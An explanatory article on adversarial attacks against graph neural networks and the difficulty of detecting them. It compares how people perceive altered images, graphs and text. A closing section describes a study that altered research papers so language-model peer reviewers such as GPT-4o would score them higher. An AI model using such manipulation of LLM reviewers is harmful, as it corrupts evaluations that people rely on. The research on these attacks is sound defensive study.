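# Detecting adversarial examples in graph data: why there are few methods and why visual checking does not carry over from images

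## What is an adversarial change to a graph, and what does it mean to detect one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the textbook case, a change too slight for a person to see in a photograph leads an image classifier to label a panda as a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reviews this weakness in all three kinds of data. A graph is a record of which things connect to which, such as the friendships in a social network. An attacker can alter it by adding a few false friendships, or a new account that follows carefully chosen people.

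A detector is a procedure for finding such alterations. Work on protecting graph models lags behind the work on images, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still describes it as relatively under-explored. A person can see at a glance that the altered panda is a panda, but has no comparable way to judge an altered network.

### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges, with each edge joining two nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Two tables of numbers hold the data. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 where they do not. The attribute matrix $X$ has one row describing each node. For a paper, this row usually records which words the paper contains.

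Researchers test most of their methods on the same few citation networks. One of them, Cora-ML, has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges in the version that the early attack papers use, and each paper belongs to one of seven topics. The usual task is node classification, in which the model receives the whole graph and the topics of a few papers, then predicts the topics of the rest. In graph classification, the model labels an entire graph. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) gives drug molecules and brain graphs as examples.

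Edges help with node classification because papers tend to cite papers on their own topic, a tendency called homophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures it as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class, and *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) gives 0.5 as the usual threshold for calling a graph highly homophilous. The common test graphs are well above that. *GCON* (2024), which uses a variant that averages each node's fraction, reports 0.81 for Cora-ML, 0.79 for PubMed and 0.71 for CiteSeer, but only 0.22 for the Actor dataset.

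A graph neural network (GNN) exploits homophily by repeatedly combining each node's attributes with those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the version that turns up in most attack and defence experiments, the graph convolutional network or GCN. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

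The formula is easiest to follow from the right.

- $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that the model learns in training.
- $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node; before the first layer it is simply $X$.
- $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an added 1 for every node's link to itself, so that multiplying by it sums the rows of a node and all its neighbours.
- $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of links, the self-link included. The two factors containing it scale the sum, giving neighbour $j$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$ in the result for node $i$.
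- $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

With two such layers, the common choice, a node's predicted class depends on everything within two steps of it.

A toy example shows what this means for an attacker. It leaves out $W$ and $\sigma$ and replaces the scaled sum with a plain average over the node and its neighbours. This is a fair simplification. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) calls averaging over neighbours nearly equivalent to the GCN rule, and *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) uses this exact average, including the node itself, as a step in one of its models. In our example, a node has a score of 0.2 and its two neighbours have scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The model assigns the node to class A if the average is above zero and to class B otherwise.

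| Links of the node | Average | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The two original neighbours | (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4 | A |
| One added neighbour scoring −1.0 | 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 | A |
| Two added neighbours scoring −1.0 | −0.8 / 5 = −0.16 | B |

Two false links flip the node's class, although its own score is still 0.2 and its old neighbours are unchanged. The same two links would barely change the average for a well-connected node. If a node and its 29 neighbours average 0.4, their scores add up to 12, so it takes twelve false links to nodes scoring −1.0 to bring the average down to zero.

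### What an attacker can change, and when

The toy attack added edges. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, distinguish three kinds of change: adding or deleting edges between existing nodes, modifying node attributes, and injecting new nodes. A perturbation budget $\Delta$ limits how much the attacker may do. For changes to edges and attributes it typically caps the number of altered entries in the two matrices,

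$$\|\hat{A}-A\|_0 + \|\hat{X}-X\|_0 \le \Delta$$

where the hats mark the altered versions and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ from zero.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) represents node injection as new rows appended to $X$ and new rows and columns appended to $A$, with the original blocks left intact. A check of the old attributes and links against a backup would therefore find no changes.

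Which of these changes an attacker can make depends on the setting. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a fraudster facing a credit-scoring model might fake connections to several customers with high credit. *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation* (2022) argues that rewiring other people's accounts is often impractical, whereas opening new accounts is easy and hard to spot. Attacks that add nodes, called injection attacks, can also be very small. According to *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), many give an injected node no more links than the graph's average, and several insert one node with one edge by default. Recent work such as *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) still lets the attacker add nodes but not change existing structure.

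Most defences address changed edges, so research effort does not follow this ranking by realism. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* finds far less work on attribute attacks, though these can be very effective. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that many attacks assume an adversary can rewrite arbitrary edges, which a real one may not be able to do. Good results against rewired edges, the most common test, may therefore not show that a detector will catch the changes its user needs to detect.

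Adversarial changes also differ in when they are made. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the graph after the model has been trained, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph first, and the model is trained on the altered version. The distinction is less clear on graphs because node classification is usually transductive, meaning that the unlabelled test nodes are already in the graph during training. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point out that tampering with a test node therefore also changes the training data.

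The two attacks can do their damage in different places. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, modified a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML, then tested weights trained on the clean and poisoned graphs on both versions. Weights from the clean graph reached 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Weights from the poisoned graph reached 52% on the clean graph. The harm was in what the model had learned, so a detector that inspects the inputs to a trained model would have run too late to prevent it.

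### Nettack and Metattack

Most graph detectors owe their reported scores to tests against two attacks from those same two papers.

Nettack, an attack from 2018, tries to change the predicted class of one victim node. It can alter edges and attributes, either at the victim itself (a direct attack) or only at other nodes (an influencer attack), and it rejects changes that would noticeably disturb certain statistics of the graph. In the main experiments, the number of changes allowed was the victim's number of links plus two, because well-connected nodes are harder to push into another class, as in the toy example. Zügner and colleagues picked 40 victims in each of five random splits of the data, all correctly classified by a simplified GCN. On the clean Cora-ML graph, a full GCN classified 90% of the victims correctly. After a direct attack and retraining, it classified only 1% correctly.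 Influencer attacks through five neighbours left 67% correct. Adding random links to nodes of other classes left 61% correct, so much of the direct attack's effect came from which links it changed.

Metattack, from 2019, poisons the training data to lower accuracy across all unlabelled nodes, and the attacker does not need to know which model will be trained on that data. With 5% of the edges changed, roughly 400 edges on Cora-ML, the GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. On CiteSeer, the same share of changes made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the edges. About 81% of the changes on Cora-ML were insertions, and most of these joined papers from different classes. Zügner and Günnemann found only small statistical differences between the inserted edges and ordinary ones. They left open why the inserted edges are so destructive, and knowing this could help with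 detection.

A detector faces a few changes around one node in the first case and hundreds across the graph in the second. The two attacks may still change the graph in more similar ways than their aims suggest. *DeepInsight* (2021), a paper on detection, concludes that both work by linking target nodes to nodes with few links and by increasing the number of neighbours they share. The GCN formula partly explains this, since it gives more weight to a neighbour with few links. If *DeepInsight* is right, success against both attacks is weaker evidence that a detector works in general than success on two independent tests would be. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) still uses Nettack as a baseline for a new attack on attributes.

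### How detection differs from other defences

Xu and colleagues describe detection as checking whether an input is benign or adversarial before the model receives it. Other defences try to make the model give the right answer, whether or not they also check the input this way. Papers often discuss detection and these other defences together.

Adversarial training, the main form of robust training, fits the model to classify attacked versions of the graph correctly as well as the clean one. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, object that this trains a single model for two conflicting goals, accuracy on clean data and robustness to attack. Heavy perturbations can change a node's surroundings so much that its label no longer fits them, and training on such cases hurts accuracy on clean data. Developers therefore limit how much they perturb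 the graph during training, which leaves the model open to heavier attacks.

Purification changes the graph. A simple purifier deletes edges between nodes whose attributes have little in common, then passes the rest to an ordinary classifier. Detection can be part of this. In GOOD-AT, a method Lee and Park describe, several small networks are trained to tell clean edges from adversarial ones, and the purifier removes every edge that any of them flags. Lee and Park consider this too crude and instead train a separate model to reconstruct the clean graph in several small steps. Purification differs from pure detection mostly in how success is measured. Purification papers usually report the classifier's accuracy afterwards, and a purifier can delete many clean edges without lowering it much, whereas a detector that flagged those same edges would be charged with a false alarm for each one.

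A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, obtain one by splitting the training labels or the edges into groups, training a separate model on each group, and letting the models vote. Each altered label belongs to a single group, so it can change at most one vote and narrow the lead by at most two. If 80 models vote 61 to 19, twenty altered labels cannot overturn the result. The scheme came from image classification, where training sets are large. Splitting Cora-ML into 281 groups leaves an average of four labelled papers per group for seven topics, and Gosch and colleagues had to fill up the groups with model-generated labels and edges. Their certificates hold up to the stated number of changes with or without an attack, so they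 don't indicate whether one has occurred.

### What a detector flags, and how to score it

The smallest thing a detector can flag is an edge. An edge detector can score each existing edge in the graph, which suits attacks that add links. It misses deletions, which made up about 19% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML, because a deleted edge is no longer there to score. To catch deletions, a detector would have to consider every unlinked pair of nodes, and Cora-ML has nearly four million of those.

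A flagged node may be a victim, meaning a genuine paper or account whose surroundings in the graph someone has altered, or it may be an injected fake. A detector may also flag a set of nodes, such as a group of fake accounts that each look normal alone. Flagging a whole graph makes sense when each graph is a separate input, as with molecules, or when someone needs to decide whether a training graph is fit for use, but it doesn't show where the change is.

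Detection scores for different units, such as edges and nodes, are not comparable. In the toy example, an edge detector should flag the two new links, while a victim detector should flag the node between them. In an influencer attack, the altered edges need not touch the victim, so an edge detector could find all of them without identifying the victim.

Whatever the unit, most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold the user chooses. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Suppose a detector scores three adversarial edges at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five clean edges at 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

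| Threshold | Adversarial edges flagged | Clean edges flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

Lowering the detection threshold catches more adversarial changes but also flags more clean data by mistake. A true positive rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%.

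Many papers report the AUROC (or AUC) because it doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a random tampered item scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. The eight edges form 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one adversarial and one clean edge. The adversarial edge at 0.9 scores higher than all five clean edges, the one at 0.7 higher than four, and the one at 0.4 higher than three, so the AUROC is 12/15 = 0.8. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. None of these measures depends on how common tampering is, but the number of false alarms per correct detection does.

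## Why can people judge a changed picture but not a changed graph?

People can't quickly check a graph by eye the way they can check the altered panda. This is partly because graphs are hard to draw and read, but mainly because few people know what a given graph should contain.

### What people contribute when the data are images

Attackers keep their changes to images small so that people won't notice them. People do miss many adversarial images, so catching those takes software detectors. But people can still confirm that a changed picture shows the same object, which means the model's new answer is wrong. They also notice crude changes, such as heavy noise or odd colours, so an attacker who expects human viewers has to keep the changes subtle.

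Experiments involve thousands of images, too many for people to check, so researchers usually let a number stand in for the viewer. The pixel norm measures the distance between an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$:

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \left(\sum_i |x'_i-x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The sum runs over all colour values in the image, and $p$ sets how heavily large changes count. With $p=1$, the norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. With $p=\infty$, it is the size of the largest change, so a limit of 8/255 means that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The 0-norm counts how many values changed, and the perturbation budget for graphs counts changes in the same way.

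Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers for *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers did, and a fifth assumed without evidence that pixel norms match human perception. To test this assumption, Sen and colleagues showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and let them strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks.

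No $p$-norm fully matches perception, because people start to notice different kinds of change to a photograph at different values of the norm. One test altered 288 colour values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or concentrated around the eyes. When both versions change these values by the same amount, every $p$-norm has the same value for both. Yet the median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37. The 3-norm fit the answers best overall, but still left a good deal of variation.

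Later studies show that people's ability to spot altered images can depend a lot on the attack. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged bird photographs one at a time. They recognised over 80% of the altered images at a limit of 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. The 50 images included a clean version and four altered versions of each photograph, which gave participants some help. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports far lower rates for a newer attack. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images, and picked out only 27.4% of the altered ones at a limit of 8 and 42% at a limit of 16. The studies used different pictures and instructions, so the gap isn't due to the attack alone.

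A second test in the 2026 paper held the limit fixed at 16. Ten people saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. Because every image was altered and participants had to choose exactly half, these percentages rank the attacks against each other but don't measure how often a person would notice each attack unprompted.

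Some attacks do not limit pixel changes and instead recolour or regenerate parts of the image in ways meant to look natural. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate how modified single images looked. They counted an attack as imperceptible only if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the rating for real images. None of the six attacks met this standard. The team also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a cheap first screen, and it consistently flagged the images from four of the attacks.

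Other measures may match human judgements of image similarity better than the pixel norm does. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of adversarial images, found that pixel norms do not correlate with them, and tested fifteen other similarity measures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared human judgements with LPIPS, a distance based on the activations that two images produce inside a trained neural network, and found that the version using a network called AlexNet tracked them best. But using a network is not enough by itself, since Sen and colleagues found that distances in the last hidden layer of another network fitted their participants' answers worse than the 3-norm did.

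The pixel norm is a rough proxy for how visible a change is, but researchers can measure how rough by showing people the pictures. The graph budget uses the same mathematics, but no comparable experiments support it.

### Judging without the original

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, that graph researchers should not have borrowed the idea of an unnoticeable change from images. People can judge an image without seeing the original, but every proposed check on a graph, such as comparing the number of links per node before and after the change, needs the original graph.

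Zheng and colleagues argue this point for poisoning attacks, where the defender trains a model on a graph that may already contain false links. If the defender still has the clean graph, they can train on that, and the attack fails however subtle it is. Otherwise they have nothing to compare the altered graph with, so it matters little how close it is to the original. Even if they noticed that the overall pattern of links was off, they would not know which links to remove. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should define unnoticeability by what a defender can observe, rather than by a limit that attackers set for themselves.

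Most people have seen enough animals to recognise a panda without the original picture, but hardly anyone knows which papers a particular paper in Cora-ML ought to cite. The difference between images and graphs is less clear when the task is to detect tampering. People often need the original to tell whether someone has altered a photograph, as the poor results at 1/255 and 2/255 suggest, and Sen and colleagues let their participants go back to it at any time. A graph can also show signs of tampering without its original. Zheng and colleagues point to a defence that looks for links between nodes with dissimilar attributes.

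An old copy of the graph would help against changes made after training, but people wouldn't need to inspect it, because software can immediately list every difference between the two copies. However, a live social network gains and loses genuine links every day, and the list would mix these changes with the attacker's.

### One graph, many drawings

Every pixel in a photograph has a fixed position. A graph records only which nodes connect, so whoever displays it has to decide where to put them. The rows and columns of a five-node graph's adjacency matrix can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, all of them correct. If the graph has symmetries, some orderings give the same matrix. A chain of five nodes has 60 different matrices, because reversing the chain doesn't change which nodes connect. For the 2,810 papers in Cora-ML, the number of orderings has more than 8,000 digits.

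The usual alternative to a table is a node-link diagram, which draws nodes as dots and edges as lines. Bae, Cave and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science*, point out that both displays use space differently from most charts. The position of a dot in a node-link diagram doesn't directly encode a value, as it would in a scatterplot. The patterns in a table depend heavily on the order of its rows and columns, so a continuous path in the network may appear as scattered cells.

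The most popular way to place the nodes is a force-directed layout, which treats the graph as a physical system. All nodes push each other away, and each edge acts as a spring that pulls its two ends together. How much one false edge changes the picture depends as much on the software as on the edge. If the other nodes stay where they were, the edge only adds a single line, possibly buried under others. But if the program computes a new layout, the extra spring can pull two distant groups together and make the whole picture look different. Even an unchanged graph can look different when the layout is computed from another starting position. A defender who has only the altered graph sees a drawing whose layout already reflects the false edge.

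Layout also affects how well people read an unaltered graph. In *Stress in Graph Drawings*, Mooney, Miller and colleagues produced 405 drawings of random graphs with 10, 25 or 50 nodes, varying the stress, a measure of how far the distances on the page depart from the number of steps between nodes. Participants were more accurate at finding the shortest path between two nodes when stress was lower. Both this task and checking for a false edge involve following individual edges.

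### Large graphs

Zügner and colleagues gave two reasons in 2018 why visual checks carry over badly from images. Graph changes are discrete, since an edge either exists or does not, and large graphs do not suit visual inspection. Discreteness can also help a viewer, because an attacker can't make an edge one percent present. A careful viewer could therefore find every change in a small enough graph, but loses this advantage as the graph grows.

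Most studies of how people read graphs use graphs much smaller than the ones in question here. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of such studies, found that 126 of the 152 that reported the number of edges (83%) used graphs with fewer than 1,000 edges. Cora-ML, a test graph that is small compared with a real social network, has about 8,000. The studies with larger graphs mostly tested tools that depend on dense groups of nodes, showed that node-link diagrams perform badly at that size, or promoted ways of aggregating the data.

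An inspector can avoid the clutter by drawing only the surroundings of one suspicious node. *EDoG* (2022), which proposes a detector for adversarial edges, includes such a drawing. The victim is in the middle, and every edge that the attacker added leads to a node of the opposite class. Once the classes are known, the attack looks obvious. But the researchers already knew where the attack was, and they did not test whether viewers could find it. Without a suspicious node to start from, an inspector would have to go through the whole graph. At one minute per paper, checking Cora-ML would take about 47 hours.

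### How well people compare two graphs

Few experiments have tested whether people can spot differences between graphs. *Visual Similarity Perception of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2017) notes that there is much less research on comparing node-link diagrams than on reading a single one, and that nobody knows whether the mathematical measures of graph similarity match the criteria people use.

The most relevant experiment is in *Influence of Shape, Density, and Edge Crossings*, by Wallner, Pohl and colleagues. They showed 16 pairs of graphs to 40 people recruited from university lectures. Each pair had an original graph and, above it, an altered version with up to four extra nodes and edges. The originals ranged from 37 nodes and 42 edges to 100 nodes and 117 edges. Participants had one minute per pair to mark the differences.

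The density of the drawing mattered most. The odds that a participant found a change in a crowded area were 0.125 times the odds in a sparse area. If people find 80% of the changes in sparse areas, that ratio implies they find about 33% in crowded ones. The odds of finding a new edge were about 4.2 times as high if it crossed an existing one. Whether a change altered the graph's outline had no significant effect on whether people found it. Participants also became less certain as the graphs grew. On a scale from 1 (very certain) to 5 (very uncertain), their average rating went from 1.44 for the smallest original graph to 2.59 for the largest.

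Wallner and colleagues do not report what share of the changes people missed overall, so the experiment gives no error rate to compare with those for images. It does show that people miss changes even under favourable conditions. The participants could see the original, knew that there were differences, and worked with sparse graphs. The largest graph had 1.2 edges per node, compared with 2.8 in Cora-ML. A defender would usually have a bigger, denser graph and no original to compare it with.

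### Whether a link makes sense

After finding an edge in a drawing of a graph, a viewer must still decide whether it belongs there, which depends on what the nodes and edges represent.

von Landesberger, Pohl and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating Graph Similarity Perception*, asked 24 people to rate the similarity of pairs of six-node graphs on an eight-point scale and to think aloud. In one set of graphs, a central node labelled "Actor" was surrounded by the names of Hollywood actors. Changing the central label to "Musician" lowered the ratings far more than adding an edge did, although no edge had changed. When the altered version had a new link between Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, participants remarked that the two were a couple. When the new link joined Will Smith and Jennifer Lopez, some said that they could not tell what the links meant.

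Both added links still got the same median rating, 5 on a scale from 0 to 7. The participants rated similarity, not plausibility, so the study doesn't show whether they would have caught a false link. Their comments drew on what they knew about these particular people, and almost nobody has that kind of knowledge about most pairs of nodes in a large graph.

In a citation network, a link between papers on different topics is only weak evidence of tampering. Most of Metattack's false edges are of this kind, but so are many genuine ones. On average, about a fifth of a Cora-ML paper's links lead to papers on other topics. If the same share holds for the edges as a whole, the graph has roughly 1,500 genuine cross-topic edges, and Metattack with a 5% budget adds about 320 edges. Even if an inspector knew the topic of every paper, information the model doesn't have, at most about one in six cross-topic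 edges would be false. To tell the false edges from the genuine ones, the inspector would have to read the papers.

### Has anyone tested people on adversarial edges?

A search of preprints found no study that asked people to pick out adversarial edges, though one may exist elsewhere. In papers that propose attacks, the researchers tend to inspect their own drawings of the graphs, which is weaker evidence.

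*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) shows the Cora citation graph before and after an attack that may alter up to 5% of its links, and describes the changes as unnoticeable. It also reports that the graph becomes more interconnected as this limit rises towards 20%. *GraphCloak* (2023) alters graph data so that others cannot usefully train models on it. It shows drawings of the graphs before and after, and reports no noticeable difference for most of them.

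These judgements are weak evidence of what people can see. The researchers knew what they had changed, which should make the changes easier to see, but they also wanted their attacks to look subtle. Neither paper mentions asking independent viewers to look for the changes or counting how many they found. The drawings may well look alike, but that could be because the drawing method leaves thousands of lines overlapping, and someone who enlarged the right part might see the same attack easily.

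A test that meets the standard of the image studies would be easy to design. Researchers could show people small labelled neighbourhoods, half of them altered, and count correct answers with and without the original. Until someone does this, the claim that people can't detect adversarial edges rests on the difficulties above and on experiments with non-adversarial changes.

### Small molecules

Molecules are the most promising exception to the difficulty of judging a changed graph by eye. They are small, and their links have a precise meaning. *When Vision Meets Graphs* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that work from drawings of graphs, describes how decades of use have standardised molecular diagrams, with different kinds of line for different chemical bonds. Chemists can also check a diagram against known rules. For example, a carbon atom normally forms four bonds,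 so a chemist can see that an added edge giving it a fifth is wrong without having the original.

That is a reason to expect chemists to do well, but it isn't a result from an experiment with chemists. Their advantage is also limited, because a change that follows the rules of bonding produces another possible molecule. A chemist could say that this molecule is plausible, but not that it is the one originally recorded. It may also have different properties, so a model that changes its answer could be right. Software can also count the bonds on an atom as easily as a chemist can.

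### Models that look at drawings

If people struggle to read graphs, image models might do it for them. In 2025, Zhao, Pang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on drawings of graphs, without the node attributes or the list of edges (*The Underappreciated Power of Vision Models for Graph Structural Understanding*). On five graph-classification datasets, the best image model ranged from 6 percentage points behind the best GNN (on the chemical dataset NCI1) to 7 points ahead (on the enzyme dataset ENZYMES). The two kinds of model also tended to make different mistakes.

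The image models had a clearer lead on a new benchmark of overall structure. It tests, for instance, whether a model can recognise a ring or a set of communities, detect symmetry, and judge how strongly a graph holds together. The image models also did better when the test graphs were larger than the training graphs. Recognising a ring among noisy links is nearly the opposite of finding one false link, because it rewards a model for ignoring small irregularities. In special cases a single edge matters to the overall shape, such as a second bridge between two halves of a graph, but an attacker who only wants to change one node's class doesn't need to add such an edge.

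Models do worse when they have to read individual edges. According to the 2026 survey by Zhao and colleagues, vision-language models without special training often missed nodes or attached edges to the wrong ones. Training on graph drawings considerably reduced both errors. In other benchmarks in the survey, accuracy depended strongly on layout and drawing style, and people were better than models at recognising the same graph in two different drawings. In a test on the system maps that policy researchers draw, models identified the nodes fairly reliably but had trouble recovering the edges.

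Most of these benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well read drawings better. That would not help detection much, because a model that reads every line perfectly only recovers the adjacency matrix, which the defender already has. Drawings could still help if image models make different mistakes from a GNN and so catch tampering that it misses, but the benchmarks do not test for this.

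### Showing an inspector where to look

Another way to use human judgement is to shorten the list of edges a person has to consider. The tool GNNExplainer identifies which edges most influenced a GNN's prediction for a given node. In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if false edges caused a wrong prediction, they should be near the top of GNNExplainer's ranking.

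The tool gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and searches for the weights that best preserve the model's prediction:

$$\max_{M}\ \ln f\big(A \odot s(M),\, X\big)_{v,\hat{y}}$$

Here $f(\cdot)_{v,\hat{y}}$ is the probability that the trained GNN assigns to its predicted class $\hat{y}$ for node $v$. The matrix $M$ contains one adjustable number per possible edge, $s$ maps each number to a weight between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the adjacency matrix by these weights entry by entry. The edges with the largest weights form the explanation.

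Fan and colleagues used Nettack to attack nodes in three networks (CiteSeer, Cora and ACM), with 40 target nodes for each number of edges they examined. About 95% of the attacks succeeded. They then checked where the false edges added by the attack appeared in GNNExplainer's top 15. Their main measure, NDCG@15, is 1 if all the false edges come first and falls as they rank lower. It was around 0.4 for targets with few edges and lower for those with more.

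Fan and colleagues call this score quite high, which seems generous. A single false edge at rank $r$ scores $1/\log_2(r+1)$, so 0.4 corresponds to fourth or fifth place. An average of 0.4 could also mean that the edge came first in 40% of cases and missed the top 15 in the rest. Those two patterns would be very different for an inspector. For a node with few links, 15 edges may also cover much of the neighbourhood that affects its prediction, so the list saves less work than it would for a node with many.

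The experiment also did not test human inspectors. Fan and colleagues measured the ranking and assumed that experts would recognise the false edges in it. An inspector must first suspect that a prediction is wrong, because GNNExplainer lists influential edges for correct predictions too. Fan and colleagues also found that an attack designed around the explainer can cause both a wrong prediction and a misleading explanation. Even when the list contains the false edge, it may also contain genuine citations that influenced the prediction just as much, and the inspector must know the papers well enough to tell which one does not belong.

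## Do readers notice adversarial changes in text?

Text is discrete, just as a graph is. An attacker cannot change a word by one percent, and two different texts are never completely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Yet people can read text, and experiments show that they often notice when something is wrong with it, so discreteness is probably not what stops them from judging an altered graph.

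### Misspellings, substitutions and encodings

Some attacks misspell words. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "conjunction" changed to "conjufraction". A reader notices the error and can usually guess the intended word, but a model may not recognise the word.

Other attacks replace words with plausible alternatives. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) reproduces a film review that complains of "terrible" acting. An attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters", and made a few similar swaps. Any reader would still call the review negative, but the model's classification changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence.

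An attacker can also change how the computer stores the text. Computers store each character as a number, and characters with different numbers can look the same on screen, such as the Latin "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart. Zero-width characters take up no space, so readers cannot see them, as *Fall of Giants* (2021) explains. A word altered in either way looks normal to a reader, but the model receives a different string.

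### How often readers suspect a substitution

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Nine word-substitution attacks had altered some of the reviews, and the altered reviews had fooled a model. Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time in random order. They said whether each was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

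Participants suspected 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the originals. With equal numbers of each, that is an accuracy of about 69%. Morris and colleagues found almost the same in 2020 with a single attack, TextFooler, on sentences from film reviews. Their judges flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals, for an accuracy of 69.2%. The close agreement between two separate groups of readers makes the figure fairly credible for short reviews. It is also more informative than the attacks' own tests. TextFooler's original paper, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), for example, used two judges per task.

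Readers were worse at finding the altered words. In the reviews they suspected, Dyrmishi's participants found 45% of them. In a separate task, where they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%. Unclear writing made them suspicious. They suspected 87% of the altered reviews they rated least clear, but only 26% of those they rated clearest. All of them knew some texts had been altered, so a moderator skimming ordinary posts would probably notice less.

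### Whether the meaning survives

If a substitution changes the meaning of a text, the model's new answer may be correct. Participants in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave 72% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 89% of the unaltered ones. For two attacks, BAE and CLARE, they did so only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, but a word that fits can still reverse the reviewer's opinion.

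Morris and colleagues asked judges whether altered texts kept their original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They consider a score of 4 necessary, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and another attack 2.70. In one text, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

They then restricted TextFooler to much closer synonyms and ruled out new grammatical errors. The average rating rose to about 4, and judges could tell altered sentences from originals only 58.8% of the time, but the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. An attacker who wants to get past human readers therefore has far fewer usable changes. The trade-off is milder for some attacks. FGA, one of the nine in the 2023 study, aroused the least suspicion (47%) and still kept the original label 84% of the time.

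### Long documents and language models

Lin and colleagues tested readers on whole research papers, a harder test than short reviews. They altered the papers so that language models such as GPT-4o, acting as peer reviewers, would give them higher scores. The readers were 31 master's and PhD students who knew the field. The students first saw an altered paper next to a clean one and had to say which was altered. In a second task, they learned what kind of attack to look for and had to find the affected paragraph.

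| Change | Chose the altered paper | Could not tell | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | 62% | 55% | 96% |
| Stray punctuation (PuncAttack) | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| Word substitutions (TextFooler) | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| Word substitutions (BERT-Attack) | 50% | 72% | 8% |
| Changed writing style (StyleAdv) | 73% | 24% | 21% |

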